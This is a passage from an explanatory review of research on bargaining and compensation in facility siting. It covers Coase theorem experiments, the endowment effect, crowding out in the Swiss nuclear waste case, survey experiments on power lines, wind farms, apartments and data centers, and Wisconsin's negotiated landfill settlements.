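Without a bargain, a selfish A would choose 6 and a selfish B would choose 0. The efficient choice is 1. To get A to choose 1 when A is the controller, B has to pay enough to bring A's total to at least $11, which leaves B at most $3. The students sat in the same room and could sign a form transferring money between them, which the experimenters honored.

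With this chart, 23 of 24 pairs chose number 1. Across all versions of the experiment, students made the efficient choice in about 90% of 114 decisions. Hoffman and Spitzer had no comparison group that was barred from bargaining, but Glenn Harrison and Michael McKee ran one in 1985. None of 12 decisions reached the highest total when they banned side payments, compared with 15 of 17 when they allowed them.

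The students divided the money more evenly than the theory predicts. Over half of the 114 bargains ended within a dollar of an even split, so many controllers accepted about $7 when they could have taken $11 without anyone's consent. Hoffman and Spitzer suspected that controllers did not think winning a coin flip justified taking more. In a 1985 experiment, 61 percent of bargains ended in a nearly even split when the experimenters said nothing about who deserved control. The share fell to 32 percent when controllers had won a game and were told they had earned the right. Even splits also became rarer with higher stakes, falling from 9 of 15 to 1 of 9 when Harrison and McKee raised the gain from a deal from $1 to $2.

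The rights in a siting conflict are probably more like the earned rights. A family that has lived on a road for thirty years and a company that has paid for its land may each feel entitled to most of the gains, and then there may be no split that both consider fair.

### Larger groups and harder bargains

Hoffman and Spitzer (1986), in *Experimental Tests of the Coase Theorem with Large Bargaining Groups*, repeated the exercise with groups of up to 20. Of 445 decisions, 93 percent were efficient, including 98 percent of those in groups of 10 and 20. These results are consistent with Mailath and Postlewaite's proof that agreement becomes very unlikely as a group grows, because their theorem concerns losses that nobody else can check. Here, a chart set everyone's losses in dollars. Some students saw only their own payoffs, but they could tell each other what they were.

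One arrangement in the 1982 experiment was closer to a town with many potential hold-outs. Two of the three students in each group were joint controllers, either of whom could force a low number on the group, and each student saw only their own payoffs. These groups reached the efficient outcome in 9 of 15 cases.

Outside the laboratory, group size strongly affects whether bargaining succeeds. *Environmental applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021) cites research on oil companies that shared an underground field and lost oil by racing one another to pump it. Groups of four or five companies could agree on a plan, groups of ten to twelve could agree only to ask the state to step in, and larger groups agreed on nothing.

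Don Coursey, Hoffman and Spitzer tested bargaining over a harm worse than losing money. One student could earn $10 for doing nothing, or hold a very bitter liquid in their mouth for 20 seconds, which would earn the other student $20 to share. When the choice belonged to the student who would taste the liquid, 16 of 18 pairs agreed on the tasting and a payment. This result is encouraging for developers who hope to pay neighbors to accept noise or smells. McAdams objects that the students could see the experimenter as the source of the bad taste, whereas the neighbor of a smelly dog kennel blames its owner.

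Stewart Schwab's students did much worse in 1988, when they bargained as unions and employers over wages, vacation days, noise and the right to move work to another plant. Only 20 percent of their 108 contracts captured all the possible gains. The default rule about moving work had no clear effect on how often they reached the efficient result on that issue, but the side it favored got a better contract overall. A community benefits agreement, in which a developer promises a community money, services or limits on harm, also covers many terms at once, so Schwab's experiment may be a better guide to such agreements than bargaining over a single number. But his students bargained for grades, not cash, and may not have tried as hard.

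Efficient bargaining may not require property rights as clear as the theorem assumes. Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, found that property rights had only a limited effect on efficiency in their experiment. This matters for siting, where nobody clearly owns the permit. But *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem* reports that bargaining depends heavily on whether the gains can be divided so that no subgroup could do better by making its own deal. With three or more parties, there may be no such division, and each agreement can collapse when someone offers one of its members a better deal.

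These experiments leave out most of what makes bargaining with a town hard. The experimenters gathered the students, invited them to make a deal and enforced it. McAdams points out that many people would never think of offering a neighbor money, and that a hard bargainer may pretend not to want a meeting. Even in the laboratory, people who bargain anonymously often fail to agree, and talking face to face helps. The successes show that when bargaining is easy and the stakes are a few dollars, most people can find the efficient deal and will make it. They are weak evidence about residents who stand to lose sleep or part of their home's value, and who will still live next to one another after the vote.

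### The price of a mug

The students in Hoffman and Spitzer's experiments bargained over money, which is worth the same to whoever holds it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, instead gave coffee mugs to a random half of their subjects and let everyone trade. Because the mugs were assigned at random, about half of the people who valued them most should have started without one, so about half the mugs should have changed hands. Far fewer did. In one experiment the typical owner wanted $5.75 for a mug and the typical buyer would pay $2.25. Tokens with a fixed cash value traded as predicted, so the subjects understood the market.

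In a further version, some subjects without mugs chose between a mug and various sums of money. Like the owners, they would go home with either a mug or cash, but their typical price was $3.12 and the owners' was $7.12. Because both groups faced the same choice, wealth cannot explain the difference. Kahneman and his colleagues concluded that people dislike giving up what they have, a pattern they called the endowment effect. It undermines the invariance claim because where the mugs ended up depended on who received them first.

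Later studies disagree about how general the endowment effect is. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) found no gap between buying and selling prices for mugs after giving subjects training, paid practice and anonymity. *Experimenting with the Coase theorem*, a critique based on Medema's version of the theorem, offers four explanations of the 1990 results and finds that only one, the endowment effect, contradicts the theorem. But John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that selling prices averaged about seven times buying prices, with the highest ratios for goods people do not normally buy, such as clean air.

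A gap of that size does not have to stop a project. In the first section's data center example, the noise that remains after mitigation costs each of 1,000 homes $5,000. If residents who hold a veto ask for seven times that, the developer would have to pay $35 million instead of $5 million, which is still less than the $52 million it can afford.

### Neighbors after a judgment

Coase thought that the doctor and the confectioner in *Sturges v. Bridgman* could have struck a bargain after the court ruled. Ward Farnsworth looked for such bargains in *Do Parties to Nuisance Cases Bargain After Judgment?* (1999). He interviewed the lawyers from twenty nuisance cases in which a court had granted or refused an order to stop the nuisance. The losing side was free in every case to try to buy what it had failed to win, but the parties never bargained. The lawyers thought the parties would not have bargained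 if the other side had won, either.

They said the main reasons were that the parties had come to hate each other and did not regard the right to be free of a smell or a noise as something to trade for cash. The groups were small, so hold-outs and the cost of finding people cannot explain the result.

The sample of twenty cases is small and skewed toward failed bargaining, because neighbors who were willing to deal had probably settled before judgment. Some courts may also have given the right to the side that valued it more, which would leave nothing to bargain over. The lawyers were guessing what their clients would have done after the opposite ruling. The study is therefore better evidence about communities that have already spent years fighting a developer than about those that have just heard of a project.

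Experiments on settling lawsuits suggest that the timing of an offer matters. McAdams describes one in which George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and others gave students the same 27 pages of testimony from a real accident case and had them bargain as plaintiff and defendant. The plaintiffs' guesses at the judge's award, which was $30,560, averaged $14,527 more than the defendants'. In a second experiment, students who learned which side they were on only after reading the testimony settled 94 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for those who knew beforehand. Residents who learn about a data center from a campaign against it, or from the developer, are in the same position as the students who knew beforehand.

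### Small payments in moral settings

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centers began fining parents 10 shekels, then about $3, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price for the teacher's time, whereas before they had felt bad about taking it. If a developer's offer changes residents' attitudes in the same way, withdrawing it may not restore their goodwill.

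In Gneezy and Rustichini's experiment with IQ questions, mentioned earlier, students answered about 28 of 50 questions correctly for no extra pay, 23 at a tenth of a shekel per answer, and 34 or 35 at one or three shekels. Pairs of high school students collecting for charity raised 239 shekels on average when unpaid, 154 when the researchers paid them 1 percent of what they collected, and 219 when the rate was 10 percent.

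A much larger experiment found no such drop. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope (2018) had nearly 10,000 online workers press keys for ten minutes, and a bonus of one cent per thousand points raised the average score from 1,521 to 1,883. Pressing keys is dull, though, so the workers had little motivation of their own to lose. Blood donation does involve a moral motive, and the evidence there also favors payment. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2012) studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and found that gifts attracted more donors, especially when the gifts were more valuable, although many of the additional donors came from neighboring drives.

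In experiments by James Heyman and Dan Ariely (2004), people worked less hard for a small sum of money than for no pay, but a small gift of candy did not reduce their effort unless the experimenters mentioned its price. This would support offering a town a fire station instead of checks, without mentioning what the station cost. But in 2021 the journal that had published the study issued an expression of concern about its statistics, and Heyman and Ariely could not resolve that concern.

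In a study of a high-stakes conflict, Jeremy Ginges and colleagues (2007) asked 601 Israeli settlers, 719 Palestinian refugees and 535 Palestinian students to react to hypothetical peace deals that gave up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the right of return. Some read about the deal alone, some about the deal with a material benefit added, and some about a deal in which the enemy also gave up something sacred. Among people who considered the issue sacred, the material benefit increased anger and support for violence, and the enemy's sacrifice reduced them. A 2010 experiment on Iran's nuclear program found a similar backlash among a minority of Iranians, but some of the same researchers ran it, so it is not an independent check.

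Few residents feel as strongly about a quiet road as refugees do about a lost home, but some may feel that strongly about a burial ground or a family farm. Those residents may be more willing to accept a project if the developer gives up something it cares about, such as part of the site, than if it offers a larger check.

### Bargains over real pollution

Deryugina and colleagues searched for cases in which people had bargained over environmental harm. In 2016 apartment owners in a New York building paid $11 million for the air rights next door so that nobody could block their view. Owners on higher floors paid more. The mineral water company Vittel paid 26 farmers to use less fertilizer near its spring. The city of Santa Maria, California, taxed residents near a smelly feedlot and used the money to pay the owner to close it. Schiphol Airport in the Netherlands planned to buy out homeowners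 because it could not expand without the consent of a municipality whose voters disliked the noise.

In most of the substantial bargains, a government or an environmental group acted for many people, which solved the problem of getting them to agree. Polluters who paid nearly always did so to avoid losing in court. The search could find only recorded bargains, so it cannot show how often people try to bargain and fail. Deryugina and colleagues also could not tell whether any deal was the best one possible, only that both sides had preferred it to no deal.

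Cheshire, Ohio, a village of 221 people beside a coal-burning power plant, is a clear example of a whole community taking money. In 2001 a new pollution control system at the plant began to produce a bluish haze, which sometimes settled over the village. People complained of burning eyes and sores on their lips. The owner, American Electric Power, denied that the emissions were harmful. Residents hired lawyers to sue or to arrange a sale, and in April 2002 the company agreed to buy the village's 90 homes and other land for $20 million. edie's *US utility relocates local community following pollution incidents* puts the village's audited value at just under $6 million. Sellers gave up the right to sue over later illness.

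The sale avoided most of the difficulties of bargaining with many people. American Electric Power (2002) said that it had not negotiated with individual owners, and that the residents and their lawyers had decided how to divide the money. The company also did not need every house. It could withdraw if the parcels it most wanted were missing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *To Holdouts, Offer to Buy Ohio Town Is Dust in Wind*, but other owners could refuse without stopping anyone else from selling. About a dozen people refused. One of them, 82-year-old Beulah Hern, had been offered $242,000 and told the newspaper that she would not move for less than $1 million.

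It is hard to say whether $20 million was a good price, because nobody knows what a jury would have awarded, and the audited value may understate what the homes would have been worth without a power plant next door. In The Independent's *Power firm buys town for $20m*, an 87-year-old resident reported people saying the village had "sold out too cheap."

Cheshire also differs from a town that a developer asks to host something new. The plant had been there for nearly thirty years, so residents were unlikely to take the offer as a sign of harm. Each owner decided about their own house instead of voting on a public question. And the sellers were paid to leave, which is easier to accept than being paid to stay and breathe the haze. Coase's farmer, who takes money to leave a tract unplanted, makes a similar deal.

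The buyout covered only the village. Herald-Standard's *Power company offers cash for homes and promise not to sue* describes anger among business owners and people living just outside, who received no offer. According to West Virginia Record's *Settlement entered in AEP's sulfur case*, about 82 people from the area sued the company in 2004 over sulfuric acid from the plant, and the case was settled.

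## Survey experiments that offer residents compensation

The people of Cheshire sold houses beside a power plant that had been there for nearly thirty years, but a developer with a new project has to win residents over before it is built. To find out whether money would help, researchers usually describe a project to residents and ask how they would vote. In a survey experiment, they change one part of the description, such as whether it includes a payment, and compare the answers. Some researchers ask the same people twice, first without the payment and then with it. Others randomly assign people to groups that read different descriptions. Much of the disagreement among these studies comes from design choices like this one.

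### A Swiss village and its nuclear waste

In 1993 the Swiss agency responsible for nuclear waste was considering a site in Wolfenschiessen, a village of about 2,000 people in the canton of Nidwalden. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 residents to suppose that the agency had proposed the village, that government experts had examined the proposal, and that parliament had decided to build the repository there. Of those surveyed, 50.8 percent said they would accept it.

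Frey and Oberholzer-Gee then added that parliament would pay each resident of the village $2,175, $4,350 or $6,525 a year, depending on the group. Acceptance fell to 24.6 percent, or from about 155 people to about 75 in the sample of 305. At least 80 residents who would have accepted the waste without payment therefore refused it when offered thousands of dollars a year.

When the interviewers raised the offer to as much as $8,700 for people who had refused, only one person accepted. If residents had been holding out for more money or had found the first sum too small, more of them should have changed their minds. Among those who refused, 83.2 percent said they could not be bribed.

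Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the payment had crowded out civic duty. Many residents had been willing to accept the repository because the country had to put its waste somewhere, and the money made accepting it a transaction instead of a duty. *From the Price to the Crowding Effect* (Frey, 1997) describes crowding out as the only effect that systematically works against the ordinary price effect.

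The 83.2 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because "I can't be bribed" is a flattering reason to give. Someone who refused out of fear for the groundwater could also say it truthfully. The payment came from parliament, not a company. A legal duty to pay should make a payment look less like a bribe, but here the government itself seems to have looked like the briber.

The order of the questions may have exaggerated the fall. Every respondent was asked about hosting the waste without payment before hearing the version with payment. A resident who had agreed for the country's sake might seem to have wanted the money all along if she then accepted $4,350 a year. One who had refused could accept only by admitting that money had changed his mind. Both would look better if they said no. A separate group asked only about the paid version would have shown how much of the fall came from this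 pressure. The payment was also hypothetical, so residents could turn it down without losing any money and show what kind of citizens they were.

### The village votes yes

In July 1994, after a formal offer of compensation, Wolfenschiessen voted for the repository. Frey and his colleagues variously report the majority as three-fifths and two-thirds. Either figure is larger than the share of survey respondents who had accepted the repository without payment, and more than twice the share who had accepted it with payment.

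Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Reiner Eichenberger explained the reversal as a "compensation cycle" in their 1996 article *The Old Lady Visits Your Backyard*. The title alludes to a play by Friedrich Dürrenmatt in which a rich old woman offers a poor town a fortune to kill a man who once wronged her. The townspeople refuse indignantly, but they start buying things on credit and eventually kill him. In siting conflicts, an offer at first offends people who were ready to help out of public spirit, and support falls. Over the following months, residents get used to discussing the money, find respectable reasons for taking it, and accept it.

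The cycle fits what happened in Wolfenschiessen, but so do less dramatic explanations. The survey may have understated support, for the reasons above. By 1994 the offer was real and residents had had a year to learn about the project. Village voters are also not the same group as survey respondents. One village's survey and one later vote are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A developer who believed in the cycle would make an offer early and wait, while one who thought the survey understated support would give little weight to the first reaction.

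The project needed the canton's consent as well as the village's. In June 1995 about 52 percent of Nidwalden's voters rejected it. In September 2002 about 57 percent rejected a more limited plan for an exploratory tunnel, and the agency then gave up the site. Most of these voters lived outside Wolfenschiessen, so the village's deal with the developer left out people who thought the repository affected them too. Opposition in the canton grew over those seven years, but the cycle would predict that it would fall if the cycle applied to everyone who hears about an offer. It may apply only to people who expect to be paid.

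The Swiss researchers also asked how the country should choose a site. In *Panik, Protest und Paralyse*, Oberholzer-Gee, Frey and colleagues (1995) analyzed survey answers from people whom such a decision might affect and found that procedural fairness mattered most to them. Respondents disliked procedures with elements of an auction but liked giving the affected communities authority over the decision. This counts against O'Hare's reverse auction and the more refined auctions that economists designed later, even if they would find the community that minds least. The finding may also help explain why support was higher in the village's vote than in the survey. Frey reports that taking part directly in politics through referendums tends to raise civic virtue, and in 1994 the residents had a real decision to make.

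The Dutch experiment by Terwel and colleagues, in which people thought better of a company that had consulted residents, suggests the same. But it shows what outsiders consider a fair offer, not how many votes such an offer would gain.

### Power lines in Germany

Simora and colleagues had each of about 6,600 German heads of household vote only once, in an imagined referendum on new overhead power lines near their homes. All of them read that the country needed the lines for its move to renewable energy. A third read nothing about compensation. Another third read that their community would receive €100, €250 or €500 a year for each household and would have to spend it on nature conservation. The rest read that their own household would receive one of those sums.

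Among people who read nothing about money, 66.8 percent voted for the lines. The table shows the percentage of yes votes in the other groups.

| Offer per household per year | Paid to the community | Paid to the household |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 64.7 | 62.0 |
| €250 | 64.6 | 61.4 |
| €500 | 67.7 | 64.4 |
| All sums together | 65.5 | 62.6 |

Community payments made no clear difference. Household payments lowered support by 4.2 percentage points, about a sixth of the fall in Wolfenschiessen. The drop was statistically significant for €100 and €250 but not for €500. This could mean that larger payments begin to offset their own negative effect on support, as Gneezy and Rustichini found with IQ questions. But the sums were too small to test this properly, since a couple in Wolfenschiessen would have received at least $4,350 a year.

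Simora and colleagues asked people whether they were very sure of their vote. When the researchers excluded the 1,449 people who were not, the €100 and €250 household payments still lowered support. They also tried counting every unsure no as a yes, on the theory that people refuse hypothetical offers too readily. In that test the €250 payment still lowered support, but the effect of the €100 payment became borderline.

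The negative effect of payments was no longer significant when the sample excluded city dwellers, who made up over a third of respondents and are unlikely to get a new power line near their homes. Among everyone else, no payment had a significant effect in either direction. This is partly because effects are harder to detect in a smaller sample. But the estimated effects also shrank, by about 40 percent for the €100 household payment and a quarter for €250, and the estimate for €500 turned slightly positive. Simora and colleagues found no significant difference when they tested directly whether city dwellers responded differently from others, so the results don't establish that only city dwellers objected to the money. Still, the evidence that payments backfire depends partly on people with little at stake. The safest conclusion is that a few hundred euros a year does not increase support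 among people who might live near a new line.

Simora and colleagues suspected either crowding out or a signal of harm, because 37 percent of those who voted no called the compensation a bad sign. These people made up about 14 percent of respondents in the household groups, but household payments lowered support by only about 4 points, so most of them would probably have voted no anyway. Respondents offered community payments called the offer a bad sign about as often, although those payments did not clearly reduce support. If the signal were the main cause, both kinds of payment should have reduced support by similar amounts, so crowding out or the bribe effect fits slightly better. However, the two effects differ by only about 3 points, which is near the limit of what a sample of this size can detect.

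Of those who voted no, 54 percent said they would not impair the natural scenery for money, which was the most common reason. People offered community payments gave this reason more often than people offered household payments, even though the community would have had to spend the money on conservation. Of the opponents offered a community payment, 21 percent said it was of no use to them personally. The share was nearly 27 percent in cities and 14 percent in rural areas, where residents would see the improved landscape.

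Germans may be unusual in how they respond to compensation. Simora and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Cohen and colleagues, covering most of the European Union, in which offers of compensation to communities slightly raised acceptance in most countries but lowered it in Germany. An experiment that included only Germans would therefore be a poor guide to how residents of a Pennsylvania county would respond.

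### Wind farms and the word "bribe"

In a 2014 British experiment, Walker, Wiersma and Bailey gave people one of three descriptions of a possible offshore wind farm. The first described only the wind farm, the second added the benefits the community would receive, and the third added both the benefits and the charge that developers were using them to bribe communities. People who read about the benefits without the charge supported the wind farm more than people in either of the other groups.

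The later experiment by Walker and colleagues in an English seaside district went further than this one by mentioning the charge of bribery to everyone who read about the payments. On the researchers' scale, people who read that government policy required the payments scored 0.79 points higher than people who read nothing about payments. People who read that the payments were voluntary scored only 0.19 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In this study, the suspicion of bribery cancelled the benefit of a voluntary payment but didn't make it worse than no payment. That effect is much milder than the collapse in Wolfenschiessen, perhaps because these residents had no strong public-spirited commitment for the money to weaken, or because each of them answered only once.

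Walker and colleagues also tested what a developer should say about its motives. Some people read a quotation in which a developer admitted that some would inevitably see the payments as bribes, others read a denial in which the developer said it only wanted to be a good neighbor, and the rest read no statement. Support was lowest among people who read the denial, whether the payments were voluntary or required. The combination with the least support was a voluntary payment with a denial, which Walker and colleagues note is what British residents are most likely to hear in practice. But each of the seven groups had fewer than 40 people, and the differences between the statements were not statistically significant, so these results are weak evidence about what a developer should say.

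However, Jakob Knauf's 2022 study of German wind projects found that financial benefits barely changed the views of people who already opposed the projects. This is consistent with what many Germans told Simora and colleagues, that they wanted the landscape left alone. A payment that persuades undecided residents may be enough to win a vote, but it doesn't make the opponents who file lawsuits any less determined.

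### New apartments in Boston

*How self-interest and symbolic politics shape the effectiveness of compensation* (Hankinson and de Benedictis-Kessner, 2024) tested payments for accepting new apartment buildings, a familiar nuisance rather than a feared one. Nearly 600 Bostonians each looked at five imaginary buildings. The researchers drew each one onto a photograph of a real lot within about a mile of the respondent's home, at twice the height of the existing building and with three times as many apartments. They then described a payment from the developer worth $50 to $10,000 per person, to be made only if the neighborhood voted for the building. Depending on the group, the payment would be cash for every resident or improvements to parks and streets.

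About 49 percent of the votes were in favor. Doubling the payment, say from $1,500 to $3,000, raised support by 2.6 percentage points. If that pattern holds across the whole range, going from $50 to $10,000 would add about 20 points. This effect is large but expensive. In a neighborhood of 1,000 people, doubling a $1,500 payment would cost another $1.5 million and gain about 26 votes, because most of the extra money would go to people whose votes it would not change.

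The form of the payment made no detectable difference. That is surprising given a 2016 experiment by García and colleagues, cited by Hankinson and de Benedictis-Kessner, in which residents near proposed wind farms preferred public goods to private payments, probably because their communities had too few public goods. Boston may differ because payments for development are routine there, and the bribe effect should be weakest where people are used to such deals. Between 2016 and 2021, developers signed 421 agreements with Boston neighborhoods. About a third included money, with an average of $240,000.

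Doubling the payment raised support for buildings with market-rate apartments by 3.7 points, but a larger payment had no effect when half of the apartments would go to low-income tenants. Support for the buildings with low-income tenants was already about 9 points higher. Asked how the compensation had affected them, people who had seen market-rate buildings used the word "dollar" almost twice as often as people who had seen buildings with low-income tenants. Hankinson and de Benedictis-Kessner think that housing for the poor brings out people's convictions, sympathetic or hostile, and that self-interest then matters less. This effect is similar to crowding out but weaker, because the larger payment did not reduce support.

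The experiment could not test what the Swiss and German studies test best, which is whether offering some money works better than offering none. Everyone who voted had heard an offer of at least $50, so the results show only that more money works better than less. If being offered any money offends people and larger amounts gradually make up for it, the experiment would have missed the initial offense. The respondents were also not a typical cross-section of the city. The researchers emailed 46,833 registered voters to get 288 answers, and recruited many others through neighborhood associations. Those recruits are still useful to study, because three quarters of them had been to a political meeting or community forum in the past year, which makes them the people a developer is likely to face.

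### What people would charge for a data center

Surveys on data centers mostly ask people to name a price. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Virginia surveyed more than 3,200 American adults for the UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). About 65 percent opposed a data center in their local area, and fewer than 20 percent supported one. The researchers asked everyone who was not already a supporter to imagine a tech company negotiating with their local government over a one-time tax rebate for all residents. They then asked how large the rebate would have to be for them to say they supported the project. The median answer was $10,000. Another 22 percent said they would need more than $1 million or that no amount would be enough.

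Taken at face value, this means that a $10,000 rebate would win over half of the non-supporters and raise support to nearly 60 percent of the public. But every resident would receive the rebate, not only those near the site, and the institute estimates that it would cost $240 million in a county of median size. The median price also rose with income, from $10,000 for households earning less than $75,000 to $50,000 for those earning more than $150,000. A company looking for the cheapest consent would therefore tend to find it in poorer places, as the economists who designed siting auctions had feared.

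In October 2026, Heatmap, a news site that covers energy and climate, asked 2,500 registered voters what one-time cash payment they would accept for a data center near them. According to Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026), a majority would refuse any amount. Among those who named a sum, the median was again about $10,000, but the average was $146,000 because some people wrote $999,999, the most the survey allowed.

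The two medians are similar but describe different groups. The Virginia figure covers people who did not already support a data center, including some who wanted enormous sums. Heatmap's figure leaves out everyone who refused, and since they were the majority, no payment, however large, would have satisfied half of its respondents. The wording probably accounts for some of the gap. The Virginia question described a tax rebate that a local government would negotiate for everyone, while Heatmap described cash in exchange for a data center and let people answer that no amount was enough. Refusing cash can seem more principled than refusing a tax rebate. Four months of worsening publicity about data centers may account for the rest.

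Neither survey shows how an offer would affect support, because no respondents voted on the same project without one. People who name their own price also have a reason to name a high one, just as a homeowner has a reason to overstate her loss when bargaining. An answer of $999,999 may be a bargaining position, a protest or a joke.

A poll by David Shor, a Democratic pollster, comes closer to the Swiss design. In January 2026 he asked voters whether they would support new AI data centers in their community, and then whether they would if it meant a 10 percent cut in property taxes. Support rose from 31 percent to 59 percent and opposition fell from 44 percent to 18 percent, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Support for Data Centers in Shor Supply* (2026). Support halved when Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked the same people twice, but Shor's poll shows that asking twice does not always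 lower support.

Different levels of initial support help explain the difference. Half of the Swiss sample was willing to take the waste for the country's sake, so payment could displace a public-spirited motive. Fewer than a third of Shor's voters wanted a data center, and hardly any of the others can have opposed it out of civic duty, so there was little civic motivation for money to crowd out. The payments also differed, since a tax cut is a familiar result of having a large taxpayer in town and isn't given to residents in return for their votes. But a survey question that mentions the tax cut and leaves out noise and water will overstate how much a real tax cut could raise support.

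*People against data centers are really opposed to a 'bad bargain'* (Fernandez, 2026), written for Utah Public Radio, describes a September 2026 survey in which three quarters of respondents said they would be more supportive of data centers if developers offset residents' costs instead of raising them. This result also needs caution, because nearly any arrangement looks attractive compared with higher utility bills, and respondents who are more supportive may still be opposed. Even so, people seem to respond better to the idea that a developer should cover the costs it causes than to an offer of cash in exchange for consent.

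*The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) reports a randomized experiment that involved no payment but bears on how people would receive one. Each of 809 adults judged a data center, a warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill within 10 miles of their home. Respondents thought data centers would benefit their own town less than the other three facilities would. Data centers were the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance from home, and at the national level respondents rated them almost as highly as nuclear plants. They also judged data center developers the most opportunistic of the four kinds of builder, meaning the most willing to break promises and hurt the community to get ahead.

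If people dislike data centers because the benefits go elsewhere, a payment could supply the missing local benefit, and the voters in Shor's survey responded as if it would. But if they believe the developer breaks promises, they will doubt its promise to pay and suspect a catch. In the English wind farm experiment, people expected more from a payment that policy required, which suggests that having the law, or at least the local government, set the payment could avoid this problem.

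The table compares the main results. The last column gives the explanation that best fits each result, though no study rules out all the others.

| Study | Design | Sum | Recipient | Effect on support | Explanation it favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, nuclear waste | Same 305 people asked without and then with payment | $2,175 to $6,525 a year | Each resident | Fell from 50.8% to 24.6% | Crowding out or the bribe effect, perhaps exaggerated by the order of questions |
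| Simora and colleagues, power lines | Random groups | €100 to €500 a year | Each household | Fell from 66.8% to 62.6%; no clear effect outside cities | Crowding out, with expressive voting among people unlikely to get a power line |
| Simora and colleagues, power lines | Random groups | €100 to €500 a year per household | The community, for conservation | No clear change (65.5%) | None; many opponents refused to trade scenery for money |
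| Walker, Wiersma and Bailey, wind farm | Random groups | Not varied | The community | Rose, but not if people also read that the benefits were bribes | Bribe effect |
| Walker and colleagues, wind farm | Random groups | Not varied | The community | Rose if policy required the payment; no clear change if voluntary | Doubt that a voluntary payment would bring much benefit |
| Hankinson and de Benedictis-Kessner, apartments | Random sums, all above zero | $50 to $10,000 once | Each resident, or parks and streets | Rose 2.6 points with each doubling; no effect with low-income tenants | Offer too low, except where convictions outweigh self-interest |
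| Shor, data centers | Same voters asked without and then with payment | 10% off property taxes | Property taxpayers | Rose from 31% to 59% | Offer too low: residents had expected to gain too little |
| UVA National Security Institute, data centers | Non-supporters name a price | Median $10,000 once | Every resident, as a tax rebate | Half would say they support it at the median | Offer too low for most, a taboo trade-off for some |
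| Heatmap, data centers | Voters name a price or refuse | Median about $10,000 once among those who named one | The person asked, in cash | A majority refused any sum | Bribe effect or taboo trade-off |

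## Landfills, nuclear waste sites and wind farms that offered compensation

People can decide differently about a waste repository when they would have to live beside it than when they answer a survey. The village of Wolfenschiessen voted to accept what most of its residents had refused in a survey. But real offers were not made at random, and places that received one usually differed in other ways from places that did not. The most useful cases are therefore pairs of places that are alike in most respects.

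### Two state laws on waste

O'Hare's 1977 case for compensation, *Not On My Block You Don't*, argues that once neighbors are compensated, getting the amount right matters more than accurately estimating a project's uncompensated costs for a cost-benefit analysis. A small error in the analysis may not change the decision, but neighbors who are paid too little will still want to block the project. *Facility Siting and Public Opposition* attributes the trouble mainly to the usual siting process, which "solves the wrong political problems and often frustrates the right ones," rather than to defects in environmental law.

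Massachusetts's 1980 hazardous waste law required any settlement between a developer and a town to include mitigation as well as compensation. It also provided for binding arbitration and limited the grounds on which a town could keep a plant out. Several companies proposed plants, but none built one.

Wisconsin passed its law a year later and covered ordinary landfills as well as hazardous waste. The legislature wanted to be able to set aside "arbitrary or discriminatory" local rules that blocked facilities, and to give neighbors a forum for legitimate concerns. Anyone who wants to open or expand a site must negotiate with a committee from the affected municipalities. Under the Wisconsin Waste Facility Siting Board's *Negotiated Settlement*, a deal is void unless the governing body of every town, city or village that would contain part of the site approves it. If the two sides cannot agree,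 the board arbitrates.

The law produced landfills. *Compensation for Risks* (Himmelberger and Ratick) analyzed the negotiations over 24 of them about a decade after the law took effect, and *Negotiated Compensation for Solid‐Waste Disposal Facility Siting* (Nieves, Himmelberger and colleagues, 1992) called the state's success unusual. The system is still in use. In September 2022, after several years of meetings, a local committee that included two Eau Claire County representatives voted unanimously for an agreement on expanding the Seven Mile Creek landfill. The compensation includes a fee per ton of waste.

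Wisconsin's record counts against Mitchell and Carson's suspicion that the lack of a local veto was to blame in Massachusetts, because Wisconsin towns that hold out also face arbitration. The kind of waste explains more of the difference between the two states. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1980 that the country might need as many as 125 new hazardous waste sites, but no major one had opened six years later, according to Resources' *Protest, Property Rights, and Hazardous Waste*. Massachusetts therefore did no worse than states that had not adopted O'Hare's approach. A fair test of the two laws would compare the same kind of facility in both states, such as landfills or chemical plants.

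Landfills also suit bargaining better than chemical waste plants do. A landfill operator can offer to take a town's garbage, a service the town would otherwise have to buy, while a chemical waste plant has nothing comparable to offer most households. Nieves and colleagues found that communities that took compensation in kind, as free or cheaper disposal of their own waste, got more than communities that did not. Suppose a town pays $300,000 a year to get rid of its garbage, and the operator could bury it for $100,000. Both sides would prefer free disposal to a check for $200,000, because it saves the town $300,000 and costs the operator only $100,000.

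The Wisconsin agreements also covered matters unrelated to compensation, such as operating hours, according to *'Bribes' work in Wisconsin*, an article in the trade magazine *Waste Age*. Since the state carried out the technical review and issued the license, the local committee did not have to decide whether the site was safe. Hannis and Rawles wanted a similar separation for nuclear waste.

Larger landfills paid more, but less than in proportion to their capacity, so their neighbors received less for each ton buried. The lower rate may be fair for the view, which hardly worsens when a landfill doubles in size, but not for truck traffic, which roughly doubles.

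By the mid-1990s such payments were common well beyond Wisconsin. Jenkins, Maguire and Morgan (2002) collected the fees that the country's 104 largest private landfills paid their hosts in 1996. Fees varied widely and were higher where citizens took part directly in the negotiations. Citizens may have bargained harder than officials would have, or they may have insisted on taking part in places where people already cared more, which would have raised the fee anyway.

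### Buan and Gyeongju

South Korea had searched unsuccessfully for a nuclear waste site since the 1980s. In July 2003, the governor of Buan, a rural county on the west coast, volunteered the small island of Wido without the county council's agreement. The site was planned to hold low- and intermediate-level waste, such as used filters and protective clothing, and to temporarily store spent fuel, which is far more radioactive.

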